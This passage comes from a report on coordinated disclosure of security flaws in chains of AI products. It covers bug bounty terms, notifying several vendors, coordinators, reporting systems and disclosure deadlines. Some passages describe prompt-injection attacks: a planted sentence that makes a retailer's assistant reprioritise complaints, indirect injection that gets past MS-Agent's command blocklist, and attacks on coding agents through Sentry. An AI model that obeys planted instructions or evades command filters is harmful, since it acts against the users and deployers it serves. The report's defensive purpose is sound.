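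Gallagher's reason was that attackers don't care who owns the code they exploit. He also noted that flaws often appear "at the seams where components interact". According to Computer Weekly's *Microsoft expands bug bounty scheme to include third-party software*, Microsoft promised to do "whatever it takes" to fix them, which could mean writing a patch or helping the code's owner write one. Microsoft will decide case by case how much help to give.

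Under the rule, a company can be responsible for protecting its customers from a flaw it did not introduce. Few companies could write patches for every component they use, but even a small one can accept a report, check whether its product is affected and pass the details on.

The early results are modest. According to Microsoft figures in ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*, the company received more than 300 additional reports and paid over $800,000 for flaws that would not have qualified before. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges* puts all of Microsoft's awards from July 2025 to June 2026 at more than $20 million, for 2,531 eligible reports. Payments under the new rule equal about 4% of that total, though the rule existed for only the second half of the period. The rule also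 covers Microsoft's own previously excluded services, so the figures don't show how many reports concerned third-party code. They also don't show how many reports led to a repair.

The general rule covers only critical flaws that affect online services. Microsoft's individual programmes have their own terms, which keep most of the other grounds for refusal. The *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers the consumer version of Microsoft's assistant, accepts some less severe flaws and includes third-party components. But Microsoft tells researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI. The programme also normally excludes flaws that depend on a user's configuration, flaws in applications that users create, and prompt injections that affect only the attacker.

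Microsoft set a similar limit for the business version, Microsoft 365 Copilot, in its terms for a research event in February and March 2026. The terms excluded flaws in an agent that a customer had designed insecurely. An attack like EchoLeak would qualify under these rules much more easily than one like LayerX's.

Microsoft's *Open Source Bounty Program* excludes sample code, as Anthropic did with its archived SQLite server. It also excludes flaws that rely on VS Code extensions not included by default, and has a narrow exclusion for Microsoft Agent Framework, a kit for building AI agents. The framework saves an agent's progress in files called checkpoints and loads them later. If an attacker can change those files, loading them may run the attacker's code. Since June 2026, Microsoft has treated this as a "deployment security boundary failure" by whoever runs the agent, rather than a flaw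 in the framework.

Microsoft has a point, because the deployer chooses where to store the files and who can change them. But permission to change a stored file is normally less powerful than permission to run a program, so the attack can give the attacker power they didn't already have. A deployer who doesn't know this may protect the checkpoints as ordinary data when they need the same protection as program code. As with OpenCode, a clear warning would be useful whether or not Microsoft changes the framework.

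These exclusions mainly determine who gets paid. Microsoft reviews reports case by case, and a report that falls outside one programme may still earn an award under its standard policy. If a researcher receives no bounty, that does not necessarily mean the company has refused to fix the flaw.

The conditions attached to a bounty could also make a shared flaw harder to resolve. Under Microsoft's *Bounty Program Guidelines*, updated in November 2026, researchers must keep a submission confidential from third parties until Microsoft has fixed the flaw, and they lose the bounty if they set a deadline for the fix. The guidelines make no general exception for a flaw that another company also needs to repair. A researcher who finds that a Microsoft service and somebody else's plugin are unsafe together may have to choose between collecting the bounty and warning the plugin's developer.

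## Who should be told, in what order, and can a coordinator take over?

A researcher who finds a flaw in a combination of products usually has to work out alone whom to tell. The company that receives the report can pass it on but seldom seems to, and the terms of a bug bounty may forbid the researcher from telling anyone else. Researchers can easily leave out someone who could have helped. For example, Tenet Security may not have told the coding agents' makers about the attack it reported to Sentry.

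### Changing one part at a time

Before contacting anyone, the researcher needs to know which parts of the product the attack depends on. The most direct way to find out is to reproduce the attack, change one part and try again. The researcher should use test accounts and invented data on a system they control, and restore the original setup before making the next change.

In the invented furniture retailer's case, a sentence planted in a hotel's complaint makes the AI assistant move that complaint to the head of the queue. These are some changes a researcher could try with a flaw of this kind:

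| Change | Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Call the MCP server directly, with no AI involved | The server returns records it should withhold | The server has its own error, which its author can fix |
| Use a different server that returns the same text | The attack still works | The original server's code is not the cause |
| Use another provider's model | The attack stops | The original model may be easier to mislead |
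| Use another platform with the same model and server | The attack stops | The original platform may lack a useful check |
| Restore the platform's default settings | The attack stops | The deployer's settings made the attack possible |
| Update one software component | The attack stops | The component's author has already fixed the flaw, and the product's maker needs to adopt the new version |
| Remove the tool that changes priorities | The attack stops | Deployers have a way to protect themselves |

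The party that could stop an attack isn't always the one at fault. Removing the priority tool would protect the retailer, but the tool only carried out the assistant's command. If several unrelated changes would each stop the attack, the flaw probably lies in the combination of components, and the researcher should consider telling every party that could make one of those changes.

Language models complicate these tests because the same input can produce different results. Suppose the planted sentence works in 60% of attempts. If a change has no effect, a single attempt will still fail 40% of the time, but five attempts in a row will all fail only about 1% of the time. The researcher should repeat each test and record the number of attempts and successes. Even a clear result may apply only to one wording, since a model that doesn't follow the planted sentence might follow a slightly different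 one.

Testing both sides of an MCP connection is also worthwhile. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) found flaws both in servers and in client and SDK code. In one client-side case, the software used an outside service's description of itself without sanitizing it, which let an attacker inject commands. A researcher who assumed the server was at fault would have reported the flaw to the wrong developer.

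A fix can reveal another party to contact. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that four of 41 repaired flaws in MCP servers were still exploitable. One example is Markdownify, a server that converts web pages into plain formatted text, which an attacker could use to reach private network addresses. A contributor added a filter to block those addresses, but a user pointed out that the filter had inherited its weaknesses from an upstream project. Repeating the original tests after a repair can catch problems like this.

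### Who belongs on the list

The researcher can then list everyone able to fix the flaw, reduce the harm or warn the people exposed. For the retailer's assistant, the list would include the model provider, the platform and the retailer, and might include the marketplace that distributed the MCP server. The server's author belongs on it only if they could help, for example by labeling the fields that outsiders can write to.

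The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, covers cases like these in its *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure* (2020). The guidelines add two groups to the usual upstream and downstream vendors. *Peer vendors* make similar products independently or build on the same component. *Defenders*, such as system administrators and makers of security tools, protect systems from attack.

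In FIRST's general model, the finder reports to a vendor, and the vendor contacts its suppliers and the companies that use its product. Defenders develop ways to detect or block the attack, and users install the fix. FIRST acknowledges that this often goes wrong. A vendor may not know who uses its component, or may keep information from its competitors to gain an advantage.

Leaving out peer vendors can have lasting effects. FIRST's example is "httpoxy", a flaw in software that web servers use to run other programs. Somebody discovered it in 2001 and others rediscovered it many times, but nobody checked how it affected similar products. A wider investigation, which led to 14 CVE numbers, did not take place until 2016, when attackers were already exploiting the flaw.

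Publishing a defence does not guarantee other vendors will adopt it. In 1999 the developer of one program for looking up internet addresses added protection against a weakness in the shared protocol. The protection was discussed on public mailing lists, but many similar programs still lacked it in 2008, when someone demonstrated a practical attack. This suggests researchers should contact other vendors directly, even when the information is already public.

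### Everyone together, or the originator first?

If one party has to create a fix before anyone else can act, it makes sense to tell that party first. For example, when a popular MCP server package has an error, companies that bundle the package need a corrected version from its author. Telling the author first lets them confirm the error and start on a fix while few people know about it.

The author's head start should usually be short. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* recommends giving "as much information as soon as possible to all affected vendors", and notes that warning only some of them in advance may be unfair. Telling downstream companies early gives them the time they need to test and release the new version, and may let some of them switch off the affected feature before a fix exists.

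The originator should also say clearly when an update fixes a security flaw. FIRST describes a case in which OpenSSL's developers fixed a flaw in the widely used encryption library in June 2015 but did not recognise it as a vulnerability until May 2016. For those eleven months, companies that installed only the fixes labelled as security fixes remained exposed, while those that had installed the complete update were protected. Anomaly's unannounced fix to OpenCode created a similar risk for developers who saw no reason to update.

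When no party is waiting for another's fix, the researcher should normally tell them all at the same time. This applies to most flaws in combinations of products, and to weaknesses that several companies introduced independently. If one company hears first, it can refer the researcher to others that know nothing about the problem. FIRST also warns that one vendor's published fix may reveal the same flaw in other vendors' products. For instance, Google's repair of its MCP server could have led attackers to look for the same mistake in the other servers that Mohiuddin had examined.

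An originator's refusal to act is a reason to contact the remaining parties immediately. CERT/CC considers the researcher's implied obligation to keep working with a vendor to end when that vendor declines to act. The researcher may then publish or look for a coordinator. But there is still reason to give time to other vendors that are working on repairs, as many makers of MCP products were after Anthropic declined.

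### One report for everybody

All recipients should receive the same evidence, because a company that sees only part of the attack may reasonably conclude that its product is working correctly. A useful report would contain:

- the steps that reproduce the attack, with the number of successes and attempts;
- the product versions, settings and permissions used;
- the result of each change the researcher tested;
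- the action that each recipient could take;
- the names of the other parties informed, and when they heard;
- one proposed publication date.

For an ordinary programming error, the evidence can be specific. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026), a study of open-source MCP servers, gave maintainers the file name, line number, severity and a working demonstration for each flaw. A flaw in a combination of systems may have no faulty line, so the report has to provide test results instead.

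According to Longpre and colleagues, model providers need extra details, including the model's mode (such as extended reasoning) and the user's location, which can affect which laws apply.

The list of recipients lets companies contact one another and check claims that somebody else is already dealing with the problem. Few reporting forms ask for it, so the researcher may have to add it to the general description. Before submitting the report, the researcher should check that no bounty program's terms forbid telling the other recipients.

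A single date makes it less likely that one company will publish while another is still preparing. The date is only a proposal at this stage, because some recipients may have good reasons to ask for a different one. FIRST advises everyone involved to agree on expectations early, acknowledge each message and avoid relying on one contact person.

### The cost of another recipient

Every additional recipient could leak the report. CERT/CC warns that the chance of a leak grows "dramatically" with the number of parties, though it gives no figures. If each company independently had a 2% chance of leaking before publication, the chance of at least one leak would be about 6% with three companies and about 45% with 30. CERT/CC therefore recommends considering a shorter period of secrecy when many parties are involved.

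Telling more companies can also delay disclosure, because if everyone waits, the slowest company sets the date. Shi and colleagues studied 53 reported flaws in 45 MCP servers. The fixed flaws took maintainers an average of 37.3 days, while the unfixed ones had been public for an average of 92.3 days when the study ended. A researcher who waits for every small server's maintainer could wait indefinitely.

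A practical test for telling a party early is whether it can do something useful before publication that it could not do as well afterwards. The maker of a coding agent would qualify if it can add a confirmation step for all its users, while a competitor whose product is not affected can wait for the published report.

Deciding when to tell companies that deploy AI products is harder. They can often protect themselves faster than any vendor can fix the flaw, and they bear the risk until then. But a popular product may have thousands of business customers, far too many to keep the flaw secret. Telling only the largest would leave smaller companies exposed, with less help and probably fewer security staff.

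FIRST describes a compromise in which a vendor or researcher announces that a flaw exists without explaining how it works. They can name the affected product, describe the worst possible result and say where details will appear. On 28 April 2016, for example, OpenSSL's developers announced that fixes for several serious flaws would arrive on 3 May. This gave companies five days to find affected systems and prepare staff to update them.

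This kind of notice is less useful for a flaw in a combination of AI products, because the protective advice can reveal the attack. If Tenet had told companies to disconnect their coding agents from Sentry, many attackers could have guessed why. Without that advice, the companies could have done little except wait.

Most deployers should probably hear about flaws like this at the same time as the public, and the first announcement should specify which connection or permission to remove. Platforms can sometimes protect deployers earlier by changing a default setting without explaining the attack. If the researcher finds that an organisation's own system is exposed, that organisation should get a private warning before the announcement, which can describe its problem without listing everyone else who has it.

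### When an MCP server has no security contact

Many MCP server developers are hard to reach. Padilla reported 68 flaws during about ten weeks of research in 2026, mostly to individual developers. Many had no procedure for handling security reports and no SECURITY.md file, the standard place on GitHub for reporting instructions. *MCP-in-SoS* also found that some projects lacked this file.

Padilla mainly used GitHub's private security advisories. When private reporting was unavailable, he opened an issue (a message on the project's GitHub page) marked as security-related. Anyone can read an issue on a public project, so a safer first message would ask for a private contact and leave out the details of the flaw.

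Some developers fixed the problem within 24 hours, while others did not respond for weeks. Some had abandoned their projects but left the servers running. If a server went offline, that did not prove its owner had fixed it, because the same code could return at another address.

The results were more encouraging for the MCP flaws that Shi and colleagues studied. Maintainers treated 33 of the 53 as a high priority and failed to respond to only three (5.7%). But those cases came from public vulnerability records and 100 popular projects. Developers of the small servers that Padilla tested may be much more likely to leave a private report unanswered.

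Disclose.io, a project that helps researchers report flaws, offers a free tool for finding security contacts from a web address, software package, code repository or company name. According to Disclose.io's *Feedback Requested*, the tool can trace a package to its repository, then to the organisation behind it and that organisation's published contact. *Lookup.disclose.io is now live*, which announced the tool's test version, lists national computer emergency response teams as a fallback.

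Early versions of the tool sometimes confused a product's owner with the company hosting it. They traced the Python package cryptography to GitHub, which stores its code, and then to Microsoft, which owns GitHub. They linked webpack, a popular tool for building websites, to the Chinese company Tencent because one maintainer used a Tencent email service. Both reports would have gone to companies that did not maintain the software.

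In August 2026 Disclose.io asked visitors at two security conferences in Las Vegas to look for more mistakes in its lookup tool. *What Vegas Told Us About lookup.disclose.io, and What We Changed* (2026) reports that the tool had attributed customers' systems to JFrog, the software company that hosted them. The tool now identifies such companies as hosts and ranks contacts authorised by the owner above its own guesses. If it can't find the owner's contact, it suggests a coordinator.

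This distinction matters for MCP servers, because many run on shared services such as Vercel and Hugging Face Spaces and have the host's name in their web address. The host might be able to forward a message, but it did not write the server. Disclose.io also warns researchers not to ask a language model for a security contact, because the model may invent a convincing address, and its own tool doesn't use one.

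An accurate lookup shows who owns a server or package, but not whether that owner, the platform or the model provider should act. The researcher still needs the earlier test results to decide which names to look up.

### Sending one report to many organisations

Each recipient may want the report in a different form. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run or proposed by AI developers, security bodies and groups that record AI incidents. The forms ranged from seven fields (OpenAI's security form) to 53 (MITRE ATLAS, a project that collects information about attacks on AI systems). Only three systems allowed anonymous reports.

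Eight of the 12 systems had a process for coordinating with other organisations, but this figure doesn't measure how often anyone uses it. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when several models could plausibly have the same flaw. Some companies may do so privately, but a researcher can't rely on it.

FLARE-AI is an open-source reporting system designed to reduce repeated work in reporting AI flaws. Its developers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC, between June and August 2025. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found. They wanted a short form, while the organisations receiving reports wanted enough detail to investigate.

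FLARE-AI has up to 30 fields, six of them required. Reporters first say whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether somebody could exploit it deliberately, and then see only the relevant questions. FLARE-AI suggests developers, coordinators and incident databases to send the report to, based on the AI system named in it. The reporter chooses among them, and FLARE-AI sends the report by email or directly to the recipient's system. Reporters can also download the report and send it themselves.

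FLARE-AI reports are machine-readable and can include when the reporter plans to publish. Developers receive the full technical details, while incident databases receive public information. A system like this would have made it easier to tell Sentry and the makers of the affected coding agents at the same time. FLARE-AI does not store reports by default, which avoids creating a central collection of unfixed flaws that attackers could steal.

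FLARE-AI is less helpful for flaws that involve a chain of products. It suggests recipients mainly from the products the reporter names, so if the reporter names the AI model but does not realise that a plugin is involved, it may never suggest the plugin's developer. The developer of a small MCP server may not be available as a recipient at all. Longpre and colleagues leave AI supply-chain flaws to future work, including those that spread through connections to another company's model or through shared training data.

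FLARE-AI also leaves the reporter to decide the order in which to notify organisations and to resolve disagreements about dates. It could even increase the risk of a leak by making it easy to send a report to dozens of organisations. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster repairs.

### What a coordinator can take over

A coordinator can do much of the work that FLARE-AI leaves to the researcher. CERT/CC helps find and notify vendors, passes information along a supply chain and tries to resolve disputes. It can also hide the researcher's identity from the vendor, which may help a researcher who fears legal threats. FIRST adds that a coordinator can examine the flaw when the researcher and vendor disagree about its cause or severity.

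A researcher can ask a coordinator for help before any dispute arises. CERT/CC suggests doing so when a case involves too many vendors or the researcher lacks the time to manage it. A coordinator can also help when a vendor has no working contact or has stopped replying. CERT/CC considers a vendor unresponsive after at least two weeks of failed attempts to reach it, provided that the agreed publication date has passed or, if there was none, six weeks have passed since the vendor's last reply.

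When several companies share a flaw, it is probably better to involve a coordinator from the start. The coordinator can then send the first reports together and give everyone the same date. FIRST recommends choosing one lead when there are several coordinators, so anyone who uses FLARE-AI to contact more than one coordinator should say which of them, if any, has agreed to lead.

CERT/CC has published a paper on lessons from the AI cases it has handled. In *CVD for AI/ML*, a discussion among contributors to CERT/CC's disclosure guide, ahouseholder (2024) suggested adding the paper's contents to the guide, which would treat AI as a special topic within ordinary vulnerability disclosure. Longpre and colleagues found that many AI researchers don't know about CERT/CC or similar bodies, so some may be struggling with work that a coordinator could do.

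CERT/CC cannot force a vendor to reply or fix its product, although some European coordinators have a role set by law. In 2026, CERT/CC handled a flaw without the vendor's help in MS-Agent, a ModelScope framework that lets AI agents carry out tasks and run commands on a computer. MS-Agent checks commands against a list of forbidden patterns, but an attacker can get around the check and use indirect prompt injection to run their own commands.

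Itamar Yochpaz reported the flaw to CERT/CC, which notified ModelScope on 15 January and published its notice, *MS-Agent does not properly sanitize commands sent to its shell tool* (2026), on 2 March, 46 days later. By then, CERT/CC had obtained neither a patch nor a statement from the company.

CERT/CC instead advised users to run MS-Agent only with trusted or checked content, and to sandbox agents that can run commands or limit their permissions. It also suggested replacing the list of forbidden commands with a list of approved ones. CERT/CC had assigned the flaw a CVE number itself, according to the record in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-2256* (2026), so security teams could track it without ModelScope's cooperation.

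This is more than users received in some cases where the researcher dealt only with the vendor. Tenet's attack through Sentry had no CVE number, and Anomaly fixed OpenCode without publishing an advisory. Here CERT/CC could warn users even though it could not fix the flaw.

MS-Agent was a simpler case than an attack that combines Sentry with any of several coding agents. The MS-Agent notice names one vendor and one faulty check, and the CVE record lists the affected versions. For the Sentry attack, CERT/CC would first have to decide which products to name and what counts as an affected version. The MS-Agent case doesn't show how well CERT/CC could persuade several companies to divide the work.

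A researcher can hand most of the correspondence to a coordinator, and CERT/CC says many vendors welcome a report even if the reporter then withdraws. But the coordinator may not have the same accounts, settings and model version. If the researcher leaves before recording which changes stopped the attack, the coordinator may have to repeat those tests before it can tell anyone what to fix.

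## When does the disclosure clock start, and how long does it run?

When a researcher tells four companies about a flaw on four different days, a 90-day disclosure period can end on different dates, depending on whose notice starts it. The period is also getting shorter. In November 2026, Google's Project Zero and Anthropic, which both look for flaws in other people's software, announced that vendors would soon get much less time.

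### Where the published policies start counting

CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* calls for publication 45 days after "the initial report", whether or not anyone has fixed the flaw. In its advice to vendors, CERT/CC instead aims to publish 45 days after its "initial contact attempt". Suppose a researcher reports a flaw to CERT/CC on 1 March, and CERT/CC needs ten days to find the vendor. If "the initial report" means the researcher's report, CERT/CC would publish on 15 April under the policy and on 25 April under the advice. The MS-Agent notice came out 46 days after CERT/CC notified ModelScope, which fits the advice better.

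A disclosure clock that starts when the reporter tries to contact the vendor keeps running even if the vendor never opens the message. If the clock started only when the vendor replied, the least responsive vendors would get the most time.

CERT/CC can move the date if the threat is especially serious or trivial, or if the repair requires a change to an established standard. It also tells affected vendors when it plans to publish and will negotiate a different schedule if necessary.

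From 2021 until November 2026, Project Zero, Google's team for finding serious flaws in widely used software, followed a *90+30 policy*. A vendor had 90 days from notification to release a fix. If it met that deadline, Project Zero waited 30 days after the fix before publishing the details, to give users time to install it. For example, a fix on day 47 led to publication on day 77. A vendor that narrowly missed the deadline could ask for up to 14 days' grace.

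On 13 November 2026, Project Zero replaced this rule with a single deadline. The team now publishes 90 days after it reports a flaw to the vendor, whether or not a fix exists (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). It has abolished the grace period and the extra 30 days. The period will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028.

Project Zero still allows rare exceptions, such as for hardware flaws. In its FAQ, last updated in July 2025, Project Zero (2019) counted ten extensions in 2,103 cases. The longest lasted 216 days, for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

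Anthropic uses its Claude models to find flaws in other organisations' software. Its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* gives vendors 90 days if they receive the report before 1 January 2027. For reports received from that date, they will have 30 days for a critical or high-severity flaw and 45 days for any other. A critical flaw reported on 31 December 2026 therefore has a deadline of 31 March 2027, while one reported a day later has a deadline of 31 January.

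A vendor that is making progress can ask Anthropic for 14 more days. If a vendor doesn't respond within 15 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator, but the deadline stays the same. Anthropic may share some details as soon as a fix exists, but it generally withholds the full technical details for another 30 days. The policy doesn't cover flaws that outside researchers report to Anthropic, so LayerX could not have relied on these dates for its calendar attack.

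OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) similarly covers flaws in open-source and commercial software that the company finds with AI tools, through code review, or while using the software. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) says the company adopted the policy because such disclosure would become necessary as AI systems grew more capable.

### What a second vendor can expect

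The policies are clearer about the deadline for the first vendor notified than for companies that learn of the flaw later. CERT/CC's workflow diagram shows downstream companies publishing their own notices, as CERT/CC would expect in a vertical supply chain. But its basic rule sets one disclosure date for each flaw, so a company that learns of the flaw on day 40 has to negotiate if it wants more than the remaining five days.

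Project Zero reports a flaw to whoever is responsible for developing the fix. By default, it declines requests to share the report with other affected organisations and asks vendors not to pass it on unnecessarily. It has seen sharing cause leaks, slow down releases and lead to inconsistent decisions about whom to include. This approach works best when one company can produce the fix. If a flaw lies in a combination of AI products, the company that could add a confirmation step may not be the one that receives the report.

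Anthropic is more explicit. Before publishing a flaw that reflects a pattern across many projects, it aims to notify the affected parties and give every maintainer the information and support they need. But it doesn't promise the last maintainer notified a minimum number of days before publication.

Since July 2025, Project Zero has tried to help downstream companies without sending them its flaw reports. Willis (2025), announcing the trial, describes an "upstream patch gap", the time between a supplier having a fix and downstream companies building it into their products. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, Project Zero now publishes the vendor's name, the affected product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. In early November 2026, for example, it listed its 30 October report to Apple about macOS Frameworks, with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

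If a researcher did the same for a flaw in an official MCP kit, companies using the kit could ask its maintainers about the flaw and keep staff free to install an update. The announcement would be less useful for a flaw that depends on several products. Naming one product might mislead the makers of the others, and naming them all could reveal how the attack works. Willis also accepts that early notice may bring unwelcome attention to vendors with no downstream companies to warn.

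| Finder | Period | Clock starts | Possible extension | Second or downstream vendor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | Initial report or first attempt to contact the vendor | Negotiation, or more time to change a standard | Can negotiate the date |
| Project Zero | 90 days, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028 | Report to the vendor | Rare exceptions | Can see in public that a report exists, but normally gets no copy |
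| Anthropic, from January 2027 | 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws, 45 for others | Report to the vendor or maintainer | 14 days if a fix is progressing, or a separate schedule for changes to a specification | Should hear before publication if the flaw affects many projects |

### Why the periods became shorter in 2026

Project Zero and Anthropic both shortened their disclosure periods because AI makes it more likely that somebody else will find the same flaw. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) argues that a 90-day window made sense when people could expect a flaw to stay private for months. If attackers can find it within weeks, the later part of the window gives the vendor more time but users little protection.

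Silvanovich reports that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year. Anthropic also says that it sees more rediscovery as models improve. Neither announcement gives a rediscovery rate, so the evidence supports a shorter period but doesn't show that 30 days is better than 45.

Anthropic and Project Zero disagree about how long to wait after a fix before publishing full technical details. Anthropic has reduced its wait from 45 days to 30, while Project Zero has abolished its 30-day wait. Silvanovich argues that attackers can now use AI to work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately, so keeping the details private creates "a false sense of secrecy".

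Her argument is strongest for open-source software, including most of the MCP kits and servers discussed so far, because anyone can compare the old code with the new. Even before this change, Project Zero considered a public code fix usually equivalent to disclosing the flaw. Defenders have less time than attackers to make that comparison, so a late explanation may hurt them more. A delay is also unnecessary when a company fixes a hosted service for all its customers at once, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. A delay makes more sense for installed software whose code is private, such as some desktop applications, although AI may be reducing that advantage too.

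Anthropic gives vendors less time for the most serious flaws, while Project Zero uses the same period for every flaw. Anthropic also generally accepts the maintainer's view when they disagree about severity, so a maintainer who argues that a flaw is medium instead of high could gain 15 days. Project Zero doesn't vary its period because severity affects how much damage an attacker can do, but not how likely the attacker is to find the flaw. Researchers and vendors often disagree about how severe an AI flaw is, and a single period keeps those disagreements from affecting the deadline.

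When Project Zero consulted vendors, they objected that cutting the disclosure period immediately could expose users while companies were still learning to work faster. They also warned that staff might repair flaws with a deadline before more serious ones without one, and that a vendor that could not meet the deadline might stop trying. In response, Project Zero reduced the period in stages but kept the 30-day target.

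A fixed date also helps with AI flaws because nobody has to decide what counts as a fix. Silvanovich says the team often exchanged several messages with a vendor about whether one flaw was fixed, and she expects this to become harder as vendors use other protections, such as temporarily disabling a feature. With indirect prompt injection, the parties could argue indefinitely about whether a filter or a confirmation step is enough. Project Zero will still record whether a flaw is fixed, but that will no longer affect the publication date.

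Some flaws need more time. Anthropic says it will agree on a separate schedule with the vendor for software that is hard to update and for flaws that require a change to a specification. A flaw that requires a change to MCP itself could qualify.

### Four notices and one fix

Suppose a researcher finds that the furniture retailer's AI assistant sometimes sends login credentials to the wrong service. The researcher plans to allow 90 days and tells the office platform on day 0. The platform's engineers trace the error to a shared software kit, so the researcher tells the kit's maintainers on day 20. The developer of the retailer's MCP server, which uses the same kit, hears about the flaw on day 35. On day 50 the researcher learns that a second platform also uses the kit and tells its maker. The kit's maintainers release a root-cause fix on day 70, and the other three parties then have to build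 it into their products.

In the formulas below, *P* is the day of publication, *f* is the day of the fix, and *t₁* to *t₄* are the days when the four parties heard about the flaw. So *t₁* = 0, *t₂* = 20, *t₃* = 35, *t₄* = 50 and *f* = 70.

| What sets the date | Formula | Publication | Notice for the second platform | Time to adopt the fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First notice | *P* = *t₁* + 90 | Day 90 | 40 days | 20 days |
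| Last notice | *P* = *t₄* + 90 | Day 140 | 90 days | 70 days |
| Notice to the party with the fix | *P* = *t₂* + 90 | Day 110 | 60 days | 40 days |
| Release of the fix | *P* = *f* + 30 | Day 100 | 50 days | 30 days |

If the first notice sets the publication date, everyone knows it from the start and no later referral can change it. Customers who could protect themselves by disconnecting a tool also get the earliest warning. The second platform loses most, because it gets less than half the notice the first platform had and only 20 days to test and release the fix.

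If the clock starts at the last notice, the second platform gets the full 90 days, but customers may remain unaware of the flaw for 70 days after a fix exists. If the kit is open source, an attacker could study the fix during that time and use what they learn to attack products that have not yet adopted it.

If the clock starts when the kit's maintainers are notified, they do not lose time to the first platform's investigation, which matters because they have the most work to do. But this rule works only if the parties agree on who can fix the flaw. In a dispute, agreement may take months, and if a flaw has no root-cause fix, there is no party to notify that would start the clock.

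Publishing 30 days after the fix gives the other companies a clear period to adopt it, but does not guarantee them much notice. If the kit's maintainers had finished on day 30, publication would have fallen on day 60, only ten days after the second platform heard about the flaw. If the maintainers never finish, publication is delayed indefinitely. Project Zero's former rule prevented such a delay by applying the extra 30 days only when the vendor met its original deadline or the short grace period.

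### When each referral restarts the clock

A researcher who wants to be fair to every vendor may decide to give each new party a full 90 days and publish only when the last period ends. If *n* is the number of parties told so far, the rule is *P* = *tₙ* + 90. This rule gave day 140 in the example with four parties, but telling a fifth could delay publication further.

Suppose the researcher learns of another party every 60 days. The first hears on day 0, the second on day 60 and the third on day 120, so that *tₙ* = 60(*n* − 1). Publication would then fall on day 60*n* + 30:

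- with one party, on day 90;
- with five parties, on day 330;
- with ten parties, on day 630.

Publication can be delayed forever if somebody always names a new party before the current 90 days run out. This can happen even when the companies act in good faith, because each referral may be correct. When many products share a weakness, people can keep naming new parties almost indefinitely, as Tenet found when it moved from Sentry to other services that accept reports from strangers.

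The researcher could instead give the last party a shorter period and set a final limit. Suppose, as an illustration not taken from any published policy, that the last party gets 45 days, unless that would push publication past day 120. The publication date is then *P* = min(*tₙ* + 45, 120), the earlier of the two dates. In the example, the researcher publishes on day 95, which gives the second platform 45 days' notice and 25 days to adopt the fix.

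The limit shortens a party's time only if that party is told after day 75. A party told on day 100 would have 20 days, and one told on day 115 would have only five. This gives the earlier parties a reason to identify others quickly, but if they don't, the late party loses time even though it may have done nothing to cause the delay.

The capped rule also doesn't account for how long the fix takes. If the kit's maintainers needed until day 110, the researcher would publish 15 days before the fix was ready. If all four parties heard on day 0, they would have only 45 days. A researcher who wanted to guarantee the first party 90 days could use *P* = min(max(*t₁* + 90, *tₙ* + 45), 120), where "max" means the later date. In the example, this still gives day 95.

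Whether 45 and 120 are the right numbers depends on how quickly companies can respond and how soon attackers are likely to find the flaw. The rule is useful because it gives a late party some time of its own and lets everyone calculate on day 0 the latest possible disclosure date.

### The same example with shorter deadlines

The new periods make it much harder to notify the parties one at a time. If a 60-day clock starts with the first notice, the researcher publishes ten days before the kit's fix is ready. With a 30-day clock, the researcher publishes before notifying the MCP server's author or the second platform.

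Starting the clock with the party that can fix the flaw doesn't solve this either. Under Anthropic's new 30-day period for serious flaws, the kit's maintainers would have until day 50. A 14-day extension would give them until day 64, still six days short.

Now suppose the researcher tells all four parties on day 0, so no time goes to waiting for referrals. The kit's maintainers again need 50 days and release the fix on day 50, which meets a 60-day deadline and leaves the others ten days to adopt it. A 30-day deadline would still be too short.

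A researcher who wants to tell everybody on day 0 has to work out who is involved before sending the first report. None of the clocks includes that time, although users are exposed throughout it. OX Security, for example, began its research in November 2025 and contacted Anthropic in January 2026. Spending an extra month identifying every party may delay the first warning by a month, even if the published timeline looks shorter. It may be better to report after a few days of testing and then tell other parties as soon as the evidence suggests they are involved.

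### How long repairs take

Project Zero's record shows that vendors can usually meet a 90-day deadline. Of 1,927 flaws it reported between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 (85%) within 90 days and another 238 (12%) in the grace period. Project Zero published the remaining 60 (3%) without a fix. Under the new rule, the 238 flaws fixed in the grace period would also have become public before they were fixed. Vendors might have worked faster without a grace period, though, so we can't use the old figures to predict how many fixes will miss the new deadline.

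The deadlines probably improved these results. Before Project Zero existed, its researchers let vendors set the date, and many fixes took more than six months, while some never came. One vendor later responded 40% faster over seven years, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. Project Zero offers these as signs that deadlines work, but it chose the examples itself, and vendors may also have improved for other reasons.

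These vendors may have little in common with the developer of a small MCP server. The 53 MCP flaws that Shi and colleagues examined are more relevant, but their averages for fixed and unfixed flaws measure different things. Fixed flaws took an average of 37.3 days from the earliest public report to the code change that repaired them, while unfixed flaws had been public for an average of 92.3 days when the researchers stopped collecting data.

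The second average therefore understates how long the repairs will take. If a flaw had been public for 90 days when the study ended and its maintainer fixed it 60 days later, the true delay was 150 days, but the study recorded 90. If the maintainer never fixes it, the delay has no end. Statisticians call such figures *censored* because the observation stops before the event occurs.

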